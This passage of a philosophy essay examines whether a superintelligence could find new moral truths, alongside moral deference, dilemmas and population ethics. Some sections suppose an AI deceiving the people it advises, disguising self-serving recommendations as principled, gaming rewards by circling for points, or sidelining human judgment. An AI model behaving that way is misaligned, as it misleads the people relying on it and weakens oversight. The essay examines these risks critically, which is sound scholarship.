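In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with their paper, Crisp (2025) doubts that the evolutionary argument favours impartiality so clearly. He argues that natural selection probably produced a mixture of concern for oneself and for one's family. It is no more likely to have produced pure egoism than pure impartiality, so an egoist can claim the same immunity. A belief's usefulness does not count against it either, since arithmetic is both useful and true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cite thinkers from Jewish,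 Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions who seem to have converged on benevolence. Crisp answers that duties in these traditions mostly depend on roles and reciprocity, so they are quite unlike the utilitarian principle.

Crisp has nevertheless come to find egoism the less secure of the two, partly because of a thought experiment. Suppose we visit one planet whose rational inhabitants are prepared to sacrifice things of value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants are entirely unselfish. Crisp thinks the rationality of the wasteful beings is more open to doubt. Many readers will agree, but evolution helped shape the sense of value they use to judge both planets.

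Kahane (2014) raises an objection in *Evolution and Impartiality* that seems more damaging. Impartial benevolence requires the doctor to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To apply it, she needs beliefs such as that pain is bad. Evolution explains that belief at least as easily as any other evaluative belief, because animals that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits her belief that she may favour her daughter, it also discredits her belief that pain is bad for any of the three children, which leaves her unable to apply the principle.

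Some ideas of the good life, such as ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God, are harder to explain by evolution. If we discarded all the values that evolution can explain, we might be left with a utilitarianism that aimed to maximise these ways of living. Kahane thinks it would be odd if we were instead left with exactly the ethical theory that some philosophers already held.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek could say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad. But many people say that partiality to one's children also survives rational reflection, and Kahane sees no way to accept the first claim but not the second. He seems right that evolution alone gives no reason to keep one belief and reject the other. The doctor might have some other reason to treat the three children equally, but it would have to come from ethics and wouldn't depend on evolutionary theory.

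### A mind with nothing to start from

A superintelligence with no values at all would be in a worse position than the doctor. It could know every fact about the three children and deduce how each would feel and how long each would live, but it would need an evaluative premise to conclude that any of this matters. Sidgwick thought that some such premises are self-evident, in which case the machine might see that they are true. If he was wrong, it could not determine who should get the dose, even with perfect logic and complete information.

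Any real machine would have something to start from, because its developers would have trained it. A language model learns from human writing, in which parents usually save their daughters, so it doesn't really lack a human evolutionary history. Developers then reward answers that people approve of. This favours pleasing answers whether or not they are true, much as natural selection favoured judgments that kept children alive. So a debunking argument applies to the machine too, with training in place of evolution.

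A machine with different biases from ours can still be useful. If a machine with no bias towards kin disagrees with the doctor about her daughter, she has a reason to look at the case again, although the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### The new moral concepts Lu expects

Lu expects a superintelligence to diverge from us ethically, partly because it would have a different origin. The prediction applies only to an AI that can derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them. Lu doesn't think current language models can do this.

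Lu suggests that such a machine and a human might understand even the same theory differently. People find it natural for someone who believes in strict moral rules to break one to prevent a catastrophe. A machine might conclude that the person was lying about his beliefs or couldn't live up to them. If the machine kept to its own principles without exception, people might conclude that it lacked moral skill.

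Lu also describes several things a superintelligence could do that people can't. They vary a good deal in how much new moral theory they need:

| What the superintelligence does | Does it need a new basic moral premise? |
|---|---|
| Keeps a log of its moral decisions and corrects inconsistencies | No, although consistency doesn't settle which judgment to give up |
| Predicts trade wars and disputes over resources, and intervenes early | Not for the forecast, but perhaps for ranking the possible outcomes |
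| Draws up a scheme for redistributing wealth from universal principles | No, if people already accept the principles, even if they dislike the scheme |
| Simulates the experience of other species and builds an ethics that includes them | It depends on what the simulation finds |
| Discovers kinds of value other than rights, duties and utility | Yes |
| Adopts goals such as spreading intelligence or stabilising the galaxy | Yes, unless they are only a means to something people already value |

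Discoveries about other species could leave our moral premises unchanged or require a new one. Suppose the machine shows that crabs suffer when cooks boil them alive. A cook who thinks it wrong to cause needless suffering should change her methods, but her moral premises stay the same. Now suppose it finds that crabs have a state unlike pain, pleasure or anything else in human experience, and rates this state as worse than pain. That rating is a new moral premise, because it doesn't follow from the fact that crabs have the state.

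Lu suggests that if an AI's ethics became alien or even incomprehensible to humans, this would be a significant sign that superintelligence had arrived. It might be, but a faulty AI's ethics could be just as hard to understand.

### What kind of thing a novel conclusion would be

The machine discussed earlier recommended Samir on the grounds that his mind has a property no human had noticed, and that lives with more of this property count for more. What the machine has found, if anything, depends on which metaethical view is correct.

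If moral realism is true, the machine may have discovered a moral fact, and its conclusion could be true even if nobody ever accepted it. Lu argues that if moral facts can be discovered, a superintelligence is much more likely than people to find them. But Lu also cites the philosophers Michał Klincewicz and Lily Frank, who warn that without a reliable way of finding such facts, an AI built on realist assumptions may mistake a bias for a moral fact.

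Some anti-realists deny that there are moral facts, so on their views there was nothing to discover. An error theorist would say that the claim about Samir is false, like every other moral claim, though people might still find it useful to live by. A non-cognitivist would say that the claim expresses a policy, which the doctor can adopt or reject. On either view, the machine could change how people live, as an inventor does.

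On other views, morality depends on human attitudes. Suppose that what the doctor ought to do depends on the judgments she would hold after full reflection. If she would come to care about the property once she understood it, the machine has found something true that she didn't know. If no amount of reflection would make her care, its conclusion is false for her. A mind without human attitudes would have to study hers to find out which is the case.

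A relativist might add that the machine's conclusion is true by its own standards and false by ours. Lu finds this unsatisfying because much of relativism's appeal comes from the thought that we would judge as other people do if we had grown up in their culture, and nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligence.

### Knowing the answer and acting on it

A doctor who asks a machine for moral advice needs it to know the answer and to tell her honestly. According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine that knows the answer could still have almost any goal, including one that lying would help it achieve.

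Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the thesis using "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could devote all of this skill to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom's thesis could therefore be true even if there are moral facts that every fully rational being would grasp and obey, because an intelligent machine might not be fully rational in that sense.

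Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who object that the usual argument for AI danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a machine that escaped human control would have general intelligence, which includes ethical reasoning better than ours, but that only planning skill is compatible with any goal. They imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. Those who fear it suppose it could realise that killing everyone would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad, or that it should reconsider its goal.

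Häggström replies that the machine could consider all of this and still have no reason to change. Suppose an AI that wants to make paperclips wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It has to compare the two goals by some standard, and its present standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it will nearly always do better to keep its goal. One exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the first AI adopted the new goal, and offered to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

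This reply assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of that kind, and Häggström admits this makes his reasoning a little circular. The reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind could learn them, and anyone who learned them had to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. Even if the combination held, it would not guarantee human survival. If the true morality aimed only at pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

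The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested a looser connection between intelligence and morality. According to Dung, Railton thinks sensitivity to evidence and to moral features may develop together, so that removing the second would seriously damage the first. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. His view is somewhat plausible, since a mind that can't tell what frightens a child will also be bad at predicting what the child will do. But the evidence from psychopaths is mixed, as some judge dilemmas much as other people do.

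Dung answers both challenges by saying that they concern moral understanding, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns goals. He gives a similar answer to philosophers who hold that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation to act on it. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. These philosophers would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

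Dung also notes that developers of current systems choose a reward, and the system learns to collect as much of it as it can, even if this makes no sense. Some programs have learned to move in endless circles in a video game because circling earned points. This is decent evidence that a trained system can be skilled without having sensible goals. Dung leaves open whether training on every reward could produce abilities as broad as a superintelligence's.

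If Railton is right, a very capable machine will probably understand the doctor's problem well. It could still recommend whichever patient suited its own goals, and its understanding of ethics would let it make the recommendation sound principled.

### What AlphaGo had that ethics lacks

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and professionals later came to admire the move. In the fourth game, Lee played an unusual move, and AlphaGo responded with several bizarre-looking moves that really were mistakes. It lost that game. An expert who saw only the strange moves might not have been able to tell which were brilliant, but the rules of Go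 determine who won.

Lu compares a future moral AI with AlphaGo. People credit AlphaGo with insight because it learned for itself, found new strategies and changed how professionals play. Lu thinks similar signs could justify saying that an AI has its own ethics. The comparison is weakest on influence, because professionals copied AlphaGo's moves after seeing them win games, while people may adopt a moral idea because it flatters them or because a government enforces it.

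If the doctor gives her dose to the toddlers and both recover, the result confirms the medical forecast, but not that she was right to let her daughter die. She could choose a score, such as the number of children saved, and a machine might find ways to raise it that no human would have thought of. But her original moral question was whether to count only the number of children saved.

### Telling a discovery from an error

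People would need other ways to check a surprising moral conclusion. One is to ask the machine for an argument and check each step. Checking can work even when nobody could have found the argument unaided. If every premise is familiar and every step is valid, the doctor has a good reason to accept the conclusion.

Long arguments need more caution. If each of an argument's 100 independent premises is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 37 per cent. A shocking conclusion may then be a reason to look for a false premise. If the conclusion depends on a new basic moral premise, the argument can show where that premise is used but can't prove it. Even if the machine set out its case for Samir perfectly clearly, the doctor might still ask why that property of Samir's mind should count.

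Another check is whether systems that different teams built separately reach the same answer. Suppose two systems judge yes-or-no moral questions independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time. Both will be right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent, so when they agree, they are right about 94 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 30 per cent of the time, their shared answers are right only about 16 per cent of the time. Agreement is therefore good evidence only if there is some other reason to think the systems do better than chance.

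Agreement on an unexpected answer is more striking. If two students independently give 7,391 as the answer to a sum, it is unlikely that both guessed. Either they worked it out correctly or something led them to the same mistake, such as a misprint in the textbook. Similarly, if two AI systems both recommended Samir because of the same unfamiliar property, they might both be right, or something such as shared training data might have led them to the same mistake. Researchers could look into this by training systems on different texts, with different methods and rewards, and checking whether they still agreed.

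Crisp thinks a philosopher should suspend judgment when she disagrees with equally capable philosophers and has no good reason to think herself better placed. If two equally capable systems gave opposite answers about Samir, the doctor would have a similar reason not to rely on either.

Researchers could also test a machine on moral questions that are now settled. For example, they might train it only on texts written before 1700 and ask it about slavery. If it condemned slavery even though most of its sources accepted it, that would be strong evidence that its reasoning could correct a widespread moral error.

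However, we can grade that test only because we already know the answer, so it has the same flaw as grading a machine against most doctors' verdicts. Beliefs that seem settled may also be vulnerable to debunking arguments. Nearly everyone would give a failing grade to a machine that denied that suffering is bad, and they would probably be right to, but they would be relying on a conviction that evolution can easily explain.

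A good record can also hide a serious weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that normally plays far better than any human. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, a tactic another program had helped find. KataGo's earlier victories hadn't revealed the problem, because its opponents had rarely played that way. A moral reasoner could have a similar weakness, and a novel conclusion may well come from a kind of case nobody had thought to test.

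The slowest check is to see whether people later endorse the conclusion. Many people who defended slavery would have been surprised to learn that their great-grandchildren were ashamed of it. If people accepted the machine's conclusion after years of free discussion and experience of living by it, that would be some evidence in its favor. But people also get used to bad arrangements, especially when those who suffer under them have little say.

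This check is harder if the machine is persuasive, but researchers could have one copy argue for the conclusion to one group of people and another copy argue just as hard against it to a second group. If each group believed what it was told, their endorsement would show only that the machine was persuasive. If most people in both groups accepted the conclusion, the machine's persuasiveness couldn't easily explain their agreement.

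Metaethics also affects how much we can conclude from later endorsement. If what we ought to do depends on what we would accept after full reflection, careful endorsement comes close to showing that the conclusion is true. For a realist, it is only evidence, because everyone could be wrong.

### Deferring to advice one cannot follow

Suppose a machine has done well on every test people could devise. It tells the doctor to give the hospital's dose to Samir, and adds that she couldn't understand the reason. Should she do as it says?

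People often defer to experts. Samir takes a drug without knowing how it works, and the doctor relies on a laboratory whose tests she couldn't perform. The philosopher David Enoch has defended moral deference on the grounds that it can reduce the risk of wronging others. If the doctor would choose wrongly in three cases out of ten and the machine in only one, she wrongs more patients by insisting on her own judgment, and wanting to think for herself seems a weak justification for that.

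Other philosophers think that morality requires more than making the right choice. Alison Hills stresses moral understanding, which involves grasping why an act is right and being able to explain the reasons and apply them to new cases. A doctor who merely obeyed the machine could not explain to Nora's family why Nora went without, or tell whether the advice still applied if Samir's condition changed overnight.

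Enoch's argument seems to succeed when the machine's reliability is known, because what is at stake for Nora and Samir matters more than whether the doctor understands. But without an answer key, nobody could know that the machine errs in only one case out of ten. Laboratories can check their tests against what later happens to patients, but the machine's recommendation of Samir rests on a kind of reason that no one has ever checked. The machine's goals add to the uncertainty, since a dishonest machine could also tell the doctor that its reasons were beyond her.

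People are not very good at deciding when to trust machines either. Lu notes that people tend to rely too much on systems that seem authoritative, and to reject systems after seeing them make mistakes. Lu also worries that a superintelligence confident that it knew the moral facts could push human judgment aside. If doctors stopped making moral decisions, fewer of them could notice when the machine was wrong.

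The doctor could ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. If the machine told her to let both patients die, she should refuse unless it gave her reasons she could check. If she would otherwise toss a coin between Nora and Samir, following the machine seems to risk very little, because she has no reason of her own to prefer either patient. But if many hospitals use the same machine and it has a hidden bias against patients like Nora, those patients will lose every time, whereas a coin would favor them half the time.

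## Dilemmas that more thinking does not remove

By four in the morning, the doctor has had all the help a superintelligence could give her, but she still has only one dose of the drug. She knows that Nora and Samir will both die without it, and that either would live with it. No other dose can reach the ward in time, and half a dose would save neither of them. In this version of the case, she also knows that they are the same age and have the same life expectancy. She has made no promises, and neither patient has lied to her.

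More thinking can't give her a reason to choose one patient over the other. Suppose a machine found a sound argument that Nora should get the dose rather than Samir. Every relevant fact about Nora is also true of Samir, so swapping the names would give an equally sound argument that Samir should get it rather than Nora. The two conclusions can't both be true, so no such argument exists. The swap would fail only if the argument relied on a premise about Nora in particular, and hardly anyone believes that being Nora is a reason to get a drug.

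Real patients are never exactly alike. A superintelligence might predict that Nora would live 11 days longer than Samir. A utilitarian who counts every day would treat Nora, but most doctors would think 11 days far too little to decide who lives, and would still toss a coin. More precise predictions break ties only for people whose principles give weight to small differences.

Philosophers who deny that genuine dilemmas exist often say that one of the conflicting principles overrides the other. They can't say that here, because the same principle, that a doctor should treat her patients, supports both treatments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it makes no sense to say a principle overrides itself.

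### What the doctor ought to do

With nothing left to discover about the patients, people can still describe the doctor's duty in different ways:

- **She ought to treat each of them.** Greenspan (1983) attributes this view to Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held that a doctor with two equally needy patients ought to save each, and is guilty whatever he does.
- **She ought to treat one or the other.** This is the view on which a coin toss solves her dilemma, because she has done all she had to do as soon as either patient gets the drug.
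- **Each patient has a claim on her, but she has no duty to choose either in particular.** Greenspan separates obligations, which report commitments, from recommendations about what to do. When two commitments are equally strong and nobody can meet both, she thinks the moral code gives no particular recommendation.

On all three views, the doctor may toss a coin, but they differ over whether she has wronged Samir if Nora wins. Greenspan finds it implausible that the doctor would be guilty, and most people would probably agree. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) also denies that choosing among equally needy people is a genuine dilemma, but only if none of them has a particular claim on the chooser's help. Nora and Samir have such a claim because they are the doctor's patients.

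The view that the doctor ought to treat one patient or the other is harder to extend to Sophie, the prisoner whom the guard forces to choose between her children. The doctor can perform only one of two good actions, whereas every option Sophie has seems forbidden, since she must condemn one child or let both die. It sounds much stranger to say that Sophie has a duty to condemn one child or the other, and that she has fully met it once she names one.

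### Deriving a contradiction

The claim that the doctor ought to treat each patient leads to a contradiction if we add two principles that many people find obvious. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets out the derivation, which looks like this in her case:

1. The doctor ought to treat Nora.
2. The doctor ought to treat Samir.
3. She can't treat both.
4. If she ought to do something, she can do it. (Philosophers call this "ought implies can".)
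5. If she ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both. (This is the agglomeration principle.)
6. So she ought to treat both. (From 1, 2 and 5.)
7. But it is not true that she ought to treat both. (From 3 and 4.)

Claim 3 is a fact about the ward, so anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction has to reject one of the other claims. Opponents of genuine dilemmas, including McConnell and Earl Conee, say that claims 1 and 2 are never both true in a case like this. On their view, the doctor ought to treat one patient or the other, which she can do.

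E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg accepted that the dilemma is genuine and rejected "ought implies can". Some cases do seem to count against that principle. A man who has gambled away the money he owes can't repay it today, but his creditor may reasonably insist that he ought to. If Lemmon and Trigg are right, the doctor ought to treat both patients even though she can't.

Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected agglomeration instead. Other kinds of advice don't always combine as claim 5 requires. For example, it may be sensible to take the train and sensible to take the bus, but not sensible to take both. On their view, the doctor ought to treat each patient, but it doesn't follow that she ought to treat both.

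A second derivation needs neither of these principles. The doctor ought to treat Samir, and she can do so only by not treating Nora. If she ought to do whatever her duties make necessary, then she ought not to treat Nora. But she also ought to treat Nora, so treating Nora is both required and forbidden. This isn't yet a contradiction, because the negation of "she ought to treat Nora" is "it is not the case that she ought to treat Nora", not "she ought not to treat Nora". It becomes one if we add that nothing can be both required and forbidden.

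According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this derivation is harder to resist than the one that uses agglomeration. Lemmon believed in dilemmas, but thought that little of interest would remain in the logic of obligation without the rule that nothing is both required and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas more often deny that if something ought to happen, whatever it requires ought to happen too. They can point to the Good Samaritan, who ought to help a man wounded by robbers. He can do that only if robbers have wounded someone, but it doesn't follow that robbers ought to wound people.

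A superintelligence could find every derivation of this kind very quickly, but a proof that several claims can't all be true doesn't show which of them is false. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that kept all seven claims could also prove that the doctor should let both patients die.

### Marcus on consistency

Marcus didn't think a moral code was defective just because it required the doctor to do each of two things she couldn't do together. She counted rules as consistent if people could obey them all in some possible world. She illustrated this with a simple card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two. But the players might get through a whole game without this happening, so the rules are consistent on her definition.

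The doctor's duties are consistent in the same sense, because she could meet all of them on a well-stocked ward. Marcus therefore has a good answer to the charge that only an incoherent code could lead to a dilemma. But Marcus's definition doesn't block the derivations, so anyone who shares her view still has to reject one of the principles used in them.

Consistency also doesn't help someone who is already in a conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets but must also tell the court if he commits perjury. She could obey both rules in a world where clients never lied under oath, but that doesn't help her decide what to do about the client who has just lied. This is why Marcus added her rule about arranging life to avoid such conflicts.

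### What the doctor still owes Samir

The doctor tosses a coin, treats Nora and sits with Samir while he dies. She feels guilty, and most people would think less of her if she felt nothing. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have felt guilty about Nora, and that would have been just as appropriate. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, she would have done wrong either way, so her dilemma was genuine.

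Williams gave a well-known version of this argument in 1965. He compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. When someone discovers that two of her beliefs conflict, she has reason to think one is false, and she usually doesn't miss the one she gives up. When two of her desires conflict, she can satisfy one and still regret not satisfying the other. Williams thought that conflicting obligations were more like conflicting desires. If so, a superintelligence could tell the doctor what to do without showing that Samir's claim was a mistake.

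Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. A chess player who chooses between two good moves doesn't usually regret rejecting the other. In Samir's case, the obvious explanation for the doctor's regret is that he died, but his death gives her something to regret whether or not she broke a duty.

McConnell makes a similar reply by distinguishing regret from remorse. Regret is appropriate whenever something good has been lost, even if nobody could have prevented it. Remorse is appropriate only for someone who believes she has done wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain, but she shouldn't think she did wrong by saving his life. If the doctor's feeling about Samir is regret, it doesn't show that she wronged him. If defenders of dilemmas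 insist that it should be remorse, they are assuming that she did wrong, which is what they set out to prove.

Even guilt may be understandable when a person has done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a careful driver, Bill, who kills a boy when the boy's sled slides under his car. Bill could not have seen him and did nothing wrong. Yet many people would find it disturbing if Bill said he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology.

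These replies seem to defeat the argument from guilt, since the doctor's feelings would make sense whichever description of her duty is right. But they don't remove the moral remainder. After a coin toss settles who gets the drug, the doctor still owes Samir's daughter an explanation, and a better thinker in the doctor's place would have to give the same one.

### Can a genuine dilemma be worth asking about?

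McConnell also argues against genuine dilemmas by pointing out that people ask for advice. If an adviser believed that the doctor faced a genuine dilemma, he would tell her that she ought to treat Nora and ought to treat Samir, which she already knew. Her question makes sense only if she thinks there is an answer she doesn't know, and most people regard such questions as reasonable.

A defender of dilemmas can say that the doctor asks what to do because she can't tell whether her dilemma is genuine or she has overlooked something. McConnell answers that nobody has a criterion for telling genuine dilemmas from apparent ones. He asks what grounds people could have for believing that some dilemmas have no answer if, lacking a criterion, they should treat every dilemma as though it had one. If people should instead sometimes stop asking, defenders have to explain when.

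A superintelligence would weaken this answer. It could establish that the tie between Nora and Samir is real, and the doctor could then reasonably stop asking which one to treat. But this wouldn't show that she ought to treat Nora and also ought to treat Samir, rather than that she ought to treat one or the other.

### Is the best available action always good enough?

Conee offered a more general argument that dilemmas are impossible, which Vallentyne's *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality* (1992) sets out in steps. In a dilemma, two incompatible actions would both be obligatory. An obligatory action is one the agent must perform to satisfy morality. An action is necessary for satisfying morality only if it is part of every one of the morally best lives the agent can still lead.

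The doctor treats Nora tonight in some of her best available lives and Samir in others. Since neither treatment occurs in all of those lives, neither is obligatory on this view. She only has to live one of those lives, which she can do.

Vallentyne objects to the assumption that the best available action must meet morality's requirements. He imagines a club whose rules absolutely forbid breaking a promise. A member who makes two conflicting promises will break the rules whatever she does, even if she chooses the best available action. Defenders of dilemmas think morality can be like this too. The philosopher Lisa Tessman, for example, holds that violating some moral requirements imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for.

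Conee agrees that a club could have such rules but denies that morality does. Vallentyne concludes that nobody can settle this in a morally neutral way, because it depends on what the correct moral norms are. If he is right, a superintelligence could not use logic alone to determine whether genuine dilemmas exist. It would also need a moral premise that philosophers dispute.

### When neither option is better and they aren't equal

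Exact ties are rare outside philosophy. More often, the options differ in ways that are hard to compare. Suppose the dose would save either Nora's sight or Samir's ability to walk, and neither outcome seems better. If the outcomes were equally good, any improvement to one should make it the better choice. But if the dose would also clear up a mild rash on Nora's arm, few people would say that this settles who should get it.

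Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Its conclusion is that even if two options aren't equally good, neither has to be better than the other. Some philosophers say that such options are incomparable. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes Thomas Nagel's argument that value has several sources, that we can't always compare values from different sources, and that dilemmas can arise as a result.

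Ruth Chang thinks the options are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Part of her argument starts with a case in which the drug would give Nora only the faintest glimmer of sight. That is clearly worse than letting Samir walk, so the two outcomes are comparable. Nora's outcome is then improved a little at a time until she sees perfectly. Chang thinks no step that small could make comparable outcomes incomparable. If she is right, full sight and walking are comparable too, even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

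The small steps in this argument may mislead. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough grains does. Chang has argued that her case is different. John Broome thinks the same examples show only that "better than" is vague, so there is no sharp fact about whether sight with the rash cured is better than walking.

A more discerning mind might find a ranking that humans missed. Someone holding two stones may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after a grain of sand is added to one, but a good scale will show a difference. Perhaps Nora's sight is worth slightly more than Samir's ability to walk, and human judgment is too coarse to detect it.

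A scale measures weight, but it isn't clear what the machine would measure. It could work from the doctor's other judgments, such as how much pain she would let a patient endure to keep his sight. Those judgments might determine exactly how much of one good she would trade for another, and then the machine would have found something she didn't know. They might also leave a range, so that a rash makes no difference to the decision, six extra months of life does, and no exact point separates the two.

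Researchers could look for signs of which is true by testing machines as they improve. If the range of bonuses that fail to settle the choice shrinks towards nothing, and machines built separately arrive at the same rate, that would suggest a hidden ranking. Parity, incomparability or vagueness would be more likely if the range stops shrinking or the machines arrive at different rates. A precise score would prove little on its own, because a programmer can make a machine assign a number to anything.

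Parity also makes a simple rule such as "accept any change that isn't for the worse" risky. Suppose the doctor plans to save Nora's sight and cure her rash. She switches to saving Samir's ability to walk, which isn't worse. Then she switches to a cheaper drug that would save Nora's sight but leave the rash, and this isn't worse than saving Samir's ability to walk. She ends up with a plan that is plainly worse than her original one. To avoid this, she or the machine has to remember the options already turned down.

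### Parfit's mere addition problem

The doctor's case can be hard only because the options are tied. Other problems remain hard after more thought because several convincing principles contradict each other. A famous example is Derek Parfit's question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) of how to compare populations of different sizes. In the table, welfare is a number for how well someone's life goes, and any life above zero is worth living.

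| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 people at 100 and 100 people at 40 | 14,000 | 70 |
| B | 200 people at 75 | 15,000 | 75 |

In A+, the original hundred people are exactly as well off as they are in A. The extra people have lives worth living, and we can suppose they live on a distant island, so nobody has treated them unfairly. It is hard to see how their existence could make things worse, so A+ is not worse than A.

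B has more total welfare than A+, a higher average and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. It follows that B is not worse than A, because if A were better than B, it would also be better than A+, which we have just denied.

Many people already dislike this result, since everyone in A is better off than anyone in B. Repeating the steps makes it much worse. Each round doubles the population by adding people at 40 per cent of the current level, then gives everyone 75 per cent of that level:

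| Rounds | People | Welfare of each person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 75 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 56 | 22,500 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 24 | about 76,000 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 5.6 | about 577,000 |
| 16 | 6,553,600 | 1.0 | about 6.6 million |

After 16 rounds, six and a half million people whose lives are barely worth living have replaced a hundred people with wonderful lives. Parfit used the name "the repugnant conclusion" for the claim that, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

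Repeating these steps leaves a gap in the argument, because they show only that each population is not worse than the one before. As the doctor's switching between drugs showed, a series of changes can lead to a worse outcome even if no single change is for the worse. Someone who believes in parity could therefore accept every round and still deny that the last population is as good as the first. Parfit himself later explored a reply of this kind.

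The gap closes if adding the extra people also raises the well-being of the original hundred from 100 to 101. A+ now seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. B still has higher total and average well-being than A+, so B is better than A+. If "better than" carries over from step to step, as "taller than" does, then B is better than A.

Each response has a drawback. One could hold that only average welfare counts, so adding the people at 40 makes things worse. But then adding people with miserable lives to a population whose lives are even more miserable would be an improvement, because it raises the average. One could deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, as Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued, but then a person could move to something better at every step and end up back where she started. Or one could accept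 the conclusion. In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers and economists argued that a theory of population ethics need not avoid it to be acceptable.

### What Arrhenius proved

A cleverer theory might seem to be what is missing. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that give strong reason to doubt it. In one of them, published in 2011, he showed that no way of ranking populations can satisfy all of these conditions:

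- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
- **General non-extreme priority.** A slight gain for one person doesn't outweigh a fall from very high welfare to barely positive welfare for a large enough number of others.
- **Non-elitism.** It isn't worse to lower the best-off person's welfare slightly if this raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
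- **Weak non-sadism.** For some number of people with lives not worth living, adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many there are.
- **Weak quality addition.** For some group of excellent lives and some group of terrible ones, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

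The conditions are modest. The last one, for instance, rules out only a more extreme version of the repugnant conclusion, in which the larger population also contains people in torment. Arrhenius has also proved versions of the theorem about which choices are right rather than which populations are better, so no longer ranking populations doesn't obviously help.

No superintelligence could find a ranking that meets all five of Arrhenius's conditions, because his theorem proves that none exists. Perfect prediction would remove the conflict between standards of fairness in court, but it would not help here, because the theorem already takes everybody's welfare as known.

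A superintelligence might still find a flaw in the assumptions behind the proof. Teruji Thomas points out that some of the theorems assume a finite number of slight reductions can turn a wonderful life into one barely worth living. Someone who thinks that a few hours of great love or great music are worth more than any amount of mild contentment could deny this. But then there must be a point where making everybody's life slightly worse matters more than any increase in the number of people, and many people find that as hard to believe as the conditions.

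Every solution therefore gives up something that most people accept. This creates a problem for the test of whether a solution needs a new theory, because when accepted premises contradict one another, each solution follows from some of them. Any four of the five conditions imply that the remaining one is false, so a machine could present any of five incompatible views as a consequence of what people already believe.

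People haven't accepted a reason to give up one condition rather than another. If the machine can show that someone holds one condition much less firmly than the rest, she may be glad to drop it, and she would reach her new view by her own standards. Her theory would still have changed, because she would now accept a judgment about populations that she used to reject. Someone more attached to that condition could study the same proof and drop a different one.

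### Could a superintelligence be unable to act?

If moral principles conflict as badly as this, a mind that took all of them seriously might not know what to do. In *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, Corabi (2017) sees a realistic possibility that conflicts between the goals a superintelligent AI might adopt would leave it unable to act. He thinks its motivation would be more complicated than most writers on AI danger have supposed, though he draws no firm conclusions.

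In an old story about this kind of paralysis, a donkey stands exactly halfway between two equal piles of hay, has no reason to prefer either, and starves. The donkey is hardly rational, since it has an excellent reason to eat one pile or the other and lacks only a way to pick.

A machine advising the doctor could choose at random. A lottery also has moral value, because it gives Nora and Samir the same chance when they can't both have the drug. Random choice prevents paralysis in exact ties, and it works for options on a par as long as the machine sticks to the result.

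Drawing lots is less help when people disagree about who should be in the draw and with what odds. Suppose one dose of a drug would save either Nora or five other patients who each need a fifth of it. Some people would save the five without a lottery. Others would toss a coin, so that each of the six has an even chance. Others would draw one of the six names and treat that person's group, so that Nora has one chance in six. The machine can run any of these procedures, but to choose among them by lot, it must first decide which ones to include and what odds to give each.

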